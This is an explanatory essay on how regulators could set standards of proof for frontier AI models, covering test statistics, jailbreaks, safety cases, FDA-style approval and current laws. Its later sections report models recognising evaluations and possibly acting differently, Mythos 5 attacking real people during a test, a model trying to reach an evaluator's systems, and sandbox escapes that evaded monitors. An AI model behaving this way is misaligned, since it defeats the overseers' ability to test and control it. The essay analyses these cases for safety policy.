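A usable standard of proof needs two numbers: the highest risk that society will accept, and how confident the regulator must be that the true risk is lower. The familiar legal standards are not much help. In a civil case, for example, a claimant usually wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than not. A regulator who applied that test to safety could approve a model with a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe.

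The rule for what happens when evidence is inconclusive gets the least attention, though it probably matters most. A law could allow the model's release, block it, limit it to selected customers, or delay it for a fixed period and then allow it unless the regulator has found a danger. This choice matters because tests of frontier models often don't give clear answers.

### What clean tests can show

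Suppose a company sends its model *n* requests for help with a dangerous virus and counts any useful answer as a failure. Assume for now that the tests are independent of one another and representative of what real users will ask. The model passes them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run this long is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can then ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became surprising, which by convention means a chance of less than 5%:

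(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tests with no failures, the company can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 3,000,000 |

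Now suppose the law sets the limit at 0.01% and the company has run 3,000 clean tests. These show a rate below 0.1%, which is not enough to prove that the company meets the limit. The true rate might be 0.001%, which is within the limit, or 0.05%, which is five times the limit. At 0.05%, there would still have been a 22% chance of all 3,000 tests coming back clean.

If the regulator has to prove that the rate exceeds 0.01%, the model goes on sale, because the regulator has no failures to cite. The model stays in the laboratory if the developer has to prove that the rate is below 0.01%, because the tests do not establish that either. The model, tests and limit are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how the rules treat inconclusive evidence.

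The developer could run another 27,000 tests. This is feasible for automated questions, and even three million may be, provided that somebody can grade the answers reliably. A single failure would increase the number of tests needed, since 3,000 tests with one failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.16%.

The most informative biological tests are uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without the model and may take days per participant. If 16 people tried to complete a dangerous task with a model's help and none succeeded, the trial would rule out only success rates above about 17%. Ruling out much lower rates would require far more participants, and recruiting 30,000 novices to attempt a mock bioweapon is not practical. Regulators therefore can't hold the most important evidence to a demanding statistical standard, and have to decide how much to trust expert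 judgment instead.

Test results are also weaker evidence when the developer can choose which ones to report. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. A developer that ran 20 such batches would have a 64% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and could publish only that one. Regulators could require developers to register their tests in advance and report every result.

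### When attackers choose the question

The rule of three works well for accidents, such as a model occasionally giving a patient the wrong dose. Patients are not looking for wording that produces the error, so a large random sample of their questions is a fair guide to how often it will happen.

People who want to misuse a model look for ways past its defences. WDBO reported that researchers at Anthropic found unnamed actors attempting to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Someone trying to misuse a model chooses requests deliberately, rewording them, splitting them into innocent-looking parts, pretending to be a vaccine researcher, and keeping whatever works. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the model's defences, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attempts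 are not independent, because the person learns from the ones that fail.

Successful attacks also spread. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly any forbidden question. Once someone posts one online, the failure rate for everyone who copies it may rise from 0.1% to nearly 100% overnight. The 3,000 clean tests were accurate about the requests in the sample, but the sample did not include that prompt. Testing the same request in a thousand slightly different wordings doesn't help much, since they may all probe one weakness and count for little more than one test.

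Developers therefore also rely on red teaming, in which skilled people try to make the model fail. Red teaming gives a rough idea of how much skill and time an attack takes, rather than a failure rate. A regulator could set a standard in those terms, for example that a team of specialists with a month and full knowledge of the filters should not find a universal jailbreak. This standard is more relevant than a percentage, but it depends on how good the specialists are. A company can also cite its ability to close accounts, since an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts may lose his account after ten, but this safeguard is not available for open-weight models, which people can run without an account.

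### Affirmative safety

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed putting the burden of proof on developers. The regulator would name the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and the company would have to present a case that its activities keep each risk below its limit. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control; 1 in 10,000 for serious misinformation; and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for.

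This follows the example of nuclear power, where the designer of an American reactor must show that serious core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The sample limits for AI don't specify a period of time, which matters because a risk of 1 in 100,000 each year is a much looser standard than the same risk over a model's whole life.

No number of clean tests could establish limits like these directly, because a test covers one request whereas the limit concerns a disaster somewhere in the world. To apply the rule of three, one would have to release the model about 300,000 times and watch what happened. Reactor engineers avoid the equivalent problem by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. A developer could try something similar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, that one in 100 would succeed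 only with the model's unrestricted help, and that one in 100 gets past the filters:

100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

This comes to one expected disaster per century, a thousand times the sample limit if we read that limit as annual. Each of the three inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If all three were wrong by that much in the same direction, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 1,000, enough to turn a clear failure into a borderline pass. The calculation is still useful because it shows which estimate matters and gives critics something specific to dispute.

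Wasil and colleagues wanted regulators to consider a model's answers alongside evidence about its internal workings, its training, and the developer's organisation, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans. One test they suggested for detecting deception uses two models that give identical answers, one trained to follow instructions and the other to follow them only when it detects that someone is watching. A developer that claims to understand its models should be able to tell the two apart by examining their internal workings. This is a good test of the developer's tools, although a model trained to deceive may be easier to recognise than one that became deceptive by accident.

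"Proof" is a poor word for what this evidence provides. Mathematicians can prove that software has certain properties, but in 2024 Wasil and colleagues found few examples of formal safety guarantees for frontier models. A law that demanded mathematical proof would amount to a ban. Officials would probably avoid a ban by accepting something weaker, which might have little to do with danger. They might ask for thousands of pages of documents, which large companies can produce more easily than small ones, or for proof of some narrow property, such as that the model never uses a particular insult. Critics who make this argument often prefer the term "burden of evidence."

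A statute can require a developer to prove that a model is safe even though certainty is impossible. Courts convict people on proof that falls short of certainty, and even the strong version of the precautionary principle requires evidence only up to a threshold. But the statute should specify what the developer must demonstrate, to what level, and with what kinds of evidence. If it said only "the developer shall prove that the model is safe", whoever wrote the guidance would decide those questions.

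### A safety case for one claim

A safety case is the usual way to present this evidence. Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport developed the method after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, a company mostly had to show that it had followed the design rules, and critics thought this discouraged it from asking whether the whole system was safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how the method could apply to frontier models. The developer writes the case, someone independent reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. As part of the method, the system is treated as unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

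The developer starts with a *claim*. It should be about outcomes, because a model may be dangerous even if the company ran the latest tests. It should also state the conditions it covers, since a model that is safe with filters may not be safe without them. For biological misuse, a claim might read: "People with basic scientific training who use this model through our service will not get significant help in making a known biological weapon." This claim does not cover stolen weights, expert users or new kinds of weapon, which the company would have to address separately.

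The *argument* comes next and explains why the claim should be true. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the knowledge to help someone cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues used this inability argument in their sketch of a case for a current model, in which the developer had to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. They allowed for a year of improvement in prompting and in the tools that users attach to the model, after which the developer would need a new case.

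For the strongest models, developers have largely lost the inability argument. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documents, records that the company thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, its threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. The developer then has to argue from safeguards:

1. Filters check every conversation that could be dangerous.
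2. The filters catch nearly all dangerous requests, including disguised ones.
3. The company finds new jailbreaks and fixes them before many people can use them.
4. Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without filters.

If one of these steps fails badly, the argument fails with it, however good the evidence for the others.

The evidence has to support each step. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) was an early attempt by a company to do this in public. It argued that the safeguards against weapons misuse met the company's own standard, and Anthropic removed sensitive details before publishing it. The company's February 2026 Risk Report went further by including a section relevant to the third step, on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks were and how the company dealt with them. To find out what Mythos Preview could do without safeguards,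 Anthropic used expert red teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests. According to *CB Threat Models*, the company judged the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons to be "very low but not negligible".

This was serious work, but its first step turned out to be false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate a model's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the filters, until April 2026, so it was open when the company published its February report. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Webull reported that Anthropic fixed the gap, disclosed it in August and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there might be similar gaps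 elsewhere.

More testing of the filters would not have found the problem, because three million clean tests can show that a filter works when it is on, but not that it is on. A reviewer needed to list every way someone could reach the model and check the logs for each one. This example also shows a fairly general weakness of safety cases, which critics have long argued can create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Kierans and colleagues describe another, grimmer example from nuclear power, in which Japanese institutions went through the formal procedures before the Fukushima accident while avoiding uncomfortable knowledge.

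That makes outside challenge essential. METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR saw some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, mainly because of weaknesses in the analysis, though it did not find that the risk was high. Such a review changes nothing if the regulator has to prove danger, but if the developer has to make its case, an inadequate argument is a reason to withhold approval until the developer fixes it.

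Neither rule currently applies, because Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a voluntary framework. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, in April 2026 the company authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should request one next time.

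Liability law may make up for some of this. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not equipping the boat with a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one. A company whose safety case was as weak as its competitors' might likewise lose in court, but only after the harm had occurred.

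### A threshold without a number

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons, CB-2, is an example of a vague standard of proof. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The company had revised the threshold's definition in May 2026 to more closely match the danger it had in mind. The revision may have been an improvement, but a developer has a good deal of freedom when it writes the standard, revises it and decides whether its own model meets it.

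The next results were also hard to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's trials of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which teams worked on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants believed they could not have finished the task in the allotted 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or which details mattered.

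Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but he complained that nobody had said what higher number would have counted as crossing it. This criticism is fair, because if a company does not name in advance a result that would change its mind, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last without any of them failing.

Treating a model as below the threshold when the evidence is inconclusive makes the problem worse. gentic.news argues that this creates a bias towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels that would apply unless the developer could rule the danger out. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and again with Mythos 5, for which it adopted protections against both known and new weapons. A legislature could make this voluntary practice a rule, requiring developers to apply safeguards when a capability is uncertain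 and letting them remove those safeguards only on good evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests depend on a model acting the same way in the test as in use, an assumption that has become difficult to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

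A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure does not show how often its behaviour changed. A safety case depends on how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and there is much less evidence on that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity and linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer than it was, or by how much.

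Such results can leave an outside evaluator with nothing to report. Ivanov quotes an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's published account of its tests. Apollo Research had early access and found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A regulator who had to prove danger would have had to let the model through, while a developer who had to prove safety could not have relied on Apollo's work. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it too could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test.

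When a model suspects that it is being tested, bad behaviour is better evidence than good behaviour. It should count heavily against the model, while good behaviour should count for less than it used to. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently went ahead with attacks that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, since the model may be wrong about that, as it was in July.

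Tests of ability can also be misleading, because a model can look more capable than it is by cheating, or less capable by holding back. UK AISI describes a model that was given a test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. No score on that test would have measured the intended ability, though the attempt itself was informative.

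One response is to rely less on what a model does in tests and more on monitoring it in use. Companies commonly have a second model read an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and block anything harmful. That supports a safeguards argument, but the evidence for that argument is also weakening. UK AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, as 凤凰网 reported, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's total, and the company's safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps. So monitoring remains useful evidence, especially against elaborate misbehaviour,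 but a safety case from early 2026 that relied on it would need revising by the end of the year. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

Another response is to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because it may recognise a test without revealing this in its written output. With that access, evaluators could also alter the model's internal activity to make it less aware of the test and see whether its behaviour changes. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on the developer can easily secure this access by refusing to count any test that outsiders could not examine properly.

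### Agents that nobody can test safely

The strictest view is that no test would be good enough for some systems. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made this argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They were concerned with highly capable agents that plan over long periods, particularly those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success and so teaches it to get more reward. An agent that plans far enough ahead could find that the surest way to keep receiving reward is to take control of the reward's source and prevent people from interfering.

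To find out whether an agent would do this, a tester has to give it the opportunity. A real opportunity could make the test itself the catastrophe, but a sufficiently capable agent may recognise a fake one and behave well until a real one comes along, which would make the test uninformative. Cohen and his co-authors concluded that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them. In terms of the four choices, no developer could meet the standard of proof, the default is that the agent does not get built, and a rule that begins at release would come too late.

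The findings on evaluation awareness make this argument look stronger than it did in 2024, because one of its premises was that capable systems would recognise tests. But there are several good replies to it.

It is not obvious which frontier models belong to the class of agents that the argument covers. Developers train today's models first to predict text and then, with reinforcement learning, on tasks that may last minutes or hours. A company could reasonably deny that such a model plans over a long period in the relevant sense. But companies are training models on longer and longer tasks, so the same reply may not hold for the model's successor. A regulator would need to define this class, and any cutoff based on task length would be somewhat arbitrary.

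The dilemma also applies only to tests of behaviour. If researchers could read an agent's aims from its internal activity, they would not need to offer it an opportunity to seize control. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found no case in which this kind of research had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety. By late 2026, developers were using internal evidence in their audits. This is progress, but an audit that can detect an agent's awareness of a test without estimating how that awareness affects its behaviour is still far from establishing what the agent would do with real power. Evidence about training may be more promising, because it could be easier to show that a training method does not produce deceptive agents than to catch a deceptive agent that is trying to hide.

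Developers might also test weaker agents first. The July incident suggests that models can misbehave in tests even while they suspect a simulation, so dangerous tendencies may show up before a model can conceal them. This is a good reason to keep testing as models improve, but it does not fully answer Cohen and his co-authors. They are concerned with agents capable enough to hide such tendencies, and the good behaviour of weaker agents is only indirect evidence about how those agents would behave.

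Finally, a developer could try to show that access limits and monitoring would prevent an agent from doing serious harm, whatever its goals. That can be a sound safety case for an agent with modest abilities in a well-built sandbox. The case gets harder to make as the agent gets better at escaping, and the agents that Cohen and his co-authors want to prohibit are by definition those that would be best at it. A legislature that accepted their argument for even a small class of agents would need a trigger that works before training, based on the training method as well as the planned computing power.

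## Government approval before release

Giving developers the burden of proof has little effect unless someone can block a model's release when the proof falls short. Government agencies already have this power over medicines and aircraft. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether it could work for frontier models, using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its main example. The paper defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before some further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Most AI rules include only one of these two parts. A government may require tests and reports but have no power to act on the results, or it may require a licence but no tests of the product.

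The FDA's powers grew in stages. The 1906 law let the federal government remove dangerous medicines only after they had gone on sale. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts that in 1937 a company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of a new liquid medicine for sore throats, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. The FDA then had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the drug could go on sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress began requiring the agency's approval before sale, along with evidence that the drug worked. A legislature that wants an "FDA for AI" has to choose whether the regulator can only remove models after release, can block a release by objecting in time, or must approve each release.

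### Why a veto leads to more testing

Carpenter and Ezell argue that a veto gives firms a reason to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants more certainty than the firm does before a launch. An invented example shows how this works. A company starts out 90% confident that its new model is safe. A safe model passes every round of tests, and a dangerous one passes each round half the time. After *n* clean rounds, the chance that the model is safe is:

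0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ)

| Clean rounds | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 94.7% |
| 2 | 97.3% |
| 3 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 99.7% |

A company content with 95% would stop after two rounds, but a regulator that insists on 99.5% makes it run five. The three extra rounds account for most of the cost of approval, since Carpenter and Ezell note that firms spend far more on the experiments than on the agency's decision. If those rounds cost more than the model would earn, the company will drop it, which is a loss to everyone if the model was safe.

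If a law required five rounds of testing but gave the regulator no veto, a company could comply by running five easy ones. With a veto, weak tests waste the company's money because the regulator can reject them. Drug companies also earn most from their newest medicines, so even a profitable one needs to keep the regulator's good opinion for its next product. This should apply at least as strongly to AI companies, whose models go out of date in months.

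More testing is useful only if the tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. If a dangerous model recognises the tests and passes 99% of them, five clean rounds raise a company's confidence that its model is safe from 90% to just 90.4%, and reaching 99.5% would take more than 300. In that case, a veto could help most by making companies pay for better tests. Drug regulation offers some precedent. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

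### Whether the conditions hold for frontier models

Approval works for drugs partly because the drug industry is suited to it. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed the conditions that make an industry suitable and found that frontier AI did not clearly meet them, though they thought it might later. As of late 2026, frontier AI fits those conditions better in some respects.

An approval law would need to define how large a change to a model makes it a new product. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but developers retrain their models, users attach new tools to them, and anyone with an open-weight model can alter it. Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in 2026 alone. Defining a new product seems manageable for a model that a company runs as a service, because the company controls the changes, but I don't expect any definition to keep up with the altered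 copies of an open-weight model.

A thief can copy a model even after the government rejects it, whereas a rejected drug does no harm in storage. This is one reason to start the approval process before training ends.

The regulator also has to know whom it is regulating, and the group has to be small enough to supervise. For now, only a handful of companies can afford to develop frontier AI systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But as training methods improve, more companies will be able to reach a given level of ability, and *Certified Safe* warns that the number of applications could become unmanageable. The many businesses that build products on frontier models are harder to supervise than the developers, and these businesses often lack the access needed to test the models properly.

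Measuring the risk is the hardest condition to meet. Drug researchers know which harms to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have decades of data on how often this causes damage and how severe it is. A harm that affects one patient in 100 will almost certainly appear in a trial of several thousand. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control over AI, and the worst outcomes may never have happened. Testers also tend to look for disasters they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests of financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

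Drug trials are hard to run in secret because hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part, whereas an AI developer can test a model on its own computers and tell nobody about a bad result. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no government has a comparable workforce for AI. But a regulator with a copy of the model can repeat an automated test in hours, while the FDA cannot repeat a trial that took four years.

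Large training runs are hard to hide because they need large data centres, but a company can easily hide what it does with a finished model inside its own offices. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models.

Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the greatest obstacles to pre-release approval were enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Enforcement now looks like the easier problem, since a legislature can give inspectors access to models and data centres but cannot create a reliable test for loss of control by passing a law. That favours starting with dangers that testers can measure fairly well, such as cyberattacks, and adding others as the tests improve.

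### A certificate for each model

*Certified Safe* is the most detailed design for an AI approval system. Salvador based it mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose developer planned to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. No model had reached this threshold when he wrote.

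| Stage | What the developer does | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Discusses the project with the regulator | A report of the computing power it plans to use |
| Before training | Applies with its design, timetable, forecasts, safety measures and security | Permission to train |
| Training | Trains under inspection and agrees the requirements for release | A final model, a list of requirements and a plan for testing them |
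| Showing compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Permission to release, with conditions |
| After release | Retests the model, reports incidents and admits inspectors | Nothing, but the regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate |

The application to train must include forecasts of the model's capabilities at several points during training, each with a margin of error. If the model turns out more capable than forecast, the developer must revise the later forecasts and may have to strengthen its security. The regulator can pause the run in an extreme case, such as when a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training. Developers would have a reason to forecast honestly, because a forecast that is too high brings expensive precautions and one that is too low risks a pause.

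While the model trains, the regulator draws up the *certification basis*, the list of everything the developer must demonstrate before release. In aviation, these requirements can be very precise. One FAA rule requires a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Salvador wanted the requirements for AI to be just as easy to test wherever possible, and complete enough that any model that met them all would be ready for release. These aims conflict because a precise list may leave out an important danger, so he suggested that early versions rely more on general principles.

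The developer then runs the tests. The regulator watches some of them, repeats a sample that it does not disclose in advance, and has full access to the model's weights. If the regulator cannot confirm that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more evidence, or the developer can change the model or propose a narrower release. The model cannot be released in the meantime. Because inconclusive evidence is enough to block release, *Certified Safe* is a clear case of the strong precautionary principle.

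Salvador was candid about the problems. He graded 12 practical challenges and called five of them "deep", meaning that approval could fail without a good deal more work:

- Companies might deploy a model without permission, especially internally.
- Nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements.
- Nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that a model meets each one.
- A threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as training methods improve.
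- The process might slow American companies enough to cost the country its lead.

Two of these challenges concern the certification basis, on which the whole design depends. The FAA could write its climbing rule because engineers understand how aircraft fly and have studied many accidents. A regulator who set an equivalent figure for a model's tendency to deceive would be close to guessing.

Salvador also worried about fraud and cited Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. The comparison is more worrying now that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, because a model could mislead a regulator even if its maker was honest.

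### What AI Now learned from the FDA

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, but it doubted that the FDA's methods suit general-purpose models. A regulator can check whether a program that reads X-rays is safe and accurate, because it knows what the program is for. For a general-purpose model, the regulator would have to identify all the possible harms in advance, which the institute called potentially intractable. It suggested borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system. It also suggested requiring developers to document their models well enough for others to test the products built on them.

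This argument is persuasive for ordinary uses of AI, but not for criminal ones, because criminals do not need an approved product. The government could sensibly examine the model for a few severe dangers and leave the rest to the regulators of hospitals, banks and employers.

The institute's most original lesson comes from the FDA's attention to benefits. The agency requires evidence that a drug is effective as well as safe, since a modest risk may be worth taking for a cure but not for a placebo. AI policy has concentrated on harm and mostly taken the benefits for granted. Testing efficacy would bring approval closer to responsible innovation, because the developer would have to say what the model is for and show that it works for that purpose. A general-purpose model could involve thousands of separate claims, so a regulator might reasonably ask for evidence only where a company cites a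 particular benefit, such as faster medical research, to justify a particular risk.

AI Now also found that the FDA has the most power just before a product goes on sale, when the company most needs its cooperation, and much less afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies but had completed 26 five years later. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of approving a model in return for a promise to finish the safety work later.

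Doctors and insurers provide a second check on medicines because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that the FDA approved on weak evidence. AI has few such checks so far. Insurers could provide one by refusing to cover businesses that use poorly tested models.

### What existing law requires

No law in the European Union, California or New York requires developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. The table covers the duties that EU law sets for general-purpose models with systemic risk and those that the California and New York laws set for large developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027.

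| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer show? | That it has tested the model, reduced systemic risks and secured the weights | How it manages catastrophic risk, and what its assessments of each new model found | Much the same as in California |
| To whom? | The European Commission's AI Office | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services for risks from internal use | The public, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
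| Before what step? | Sale in the EU, but without waiting for approval | Release of a new model, or at the same time | Release of a new model, or at the same time |
| What is the sanction? | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

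The EU comes closest to a government veto over release. Salvador argued that a regulator who can force a recall also controls release in practice, because no company wants to launch a product that it will have to withdraw. The argument has some merit, and a cautious developer would probably consult the AI Office first. But the Commission has to find grounds for acting, and a recall is useless once people have copied an open-weight model. The Act does place the burden of proof on a developer that contests the presumption of systemic risk, but this narrow question affects only which rules apply, not whether the model can go on sale.

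California's law has a different purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. According to the report, the law is valuable mainly for the evidence it will produce for later policy. Its penalties are unlikely to stop a release. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties. AI Now had complained that rich technology companies treat such fines as an ordinary budget item.

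In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. Even under the original bill, the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

### The proposals of 2026

The British government has no statutory power to see a frontier model before release, let alone to stop it. The AI Security Institute tests models because companies let it. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Besides definitions of acceptable risk, the committee found these gaps in British policy:

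- powers to obtain access to models
- independent verification of companies' safety claims
- controls on training, containment and internal use
- evidence of safety before release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- powers to restrict or halt deployment
- stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- liability and redress
- protection for whistleblowers.

A country that filled the gaps on access, verification, evidence and halting would have most of an approval system. Whether the burden of proof moved to developers would depend on how it combined these elements. If a company had to submit evidence but could then release the model unless ministers intervened, Britain's system would roughly resemble American drug regulation in 1938. The committee also wanted a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and said that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government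 accountable to Parliament. A further difficulty for Britain is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the strongest models. Britain could forbid them to sell a service to British customers, but it could not keep a Chinese open-weight model off British computers.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release for models "at the true frontier". Governments would set the standards and keep the final say on important decisions. Legislation would give them graduated powers in advance, from demanding more information or safeguards to limiting access to computing power. This is a considerable concession from a large AI company. However, a government would use the test results to decide whether to impose a restriction, so it would still have to make the case for one.

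The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory safety reviews, failed in the US Senate on 29 September 2026. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and that Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. A single objection defeats such a request, so the episode does not show how a majority would have voted. The bill was one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

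Warner's September bill is separate from his Secure A.I. Development Act, which he introduced in July. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described the July bill as requiring government tests of the most advanced models before deployment. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) selects models by capability, covering those that perform well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) adds that developers would have to give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. These fines would punish a company for withholding its model, but not for releasing one that tested badly, and the minimum comes to only $36.5 million a year.

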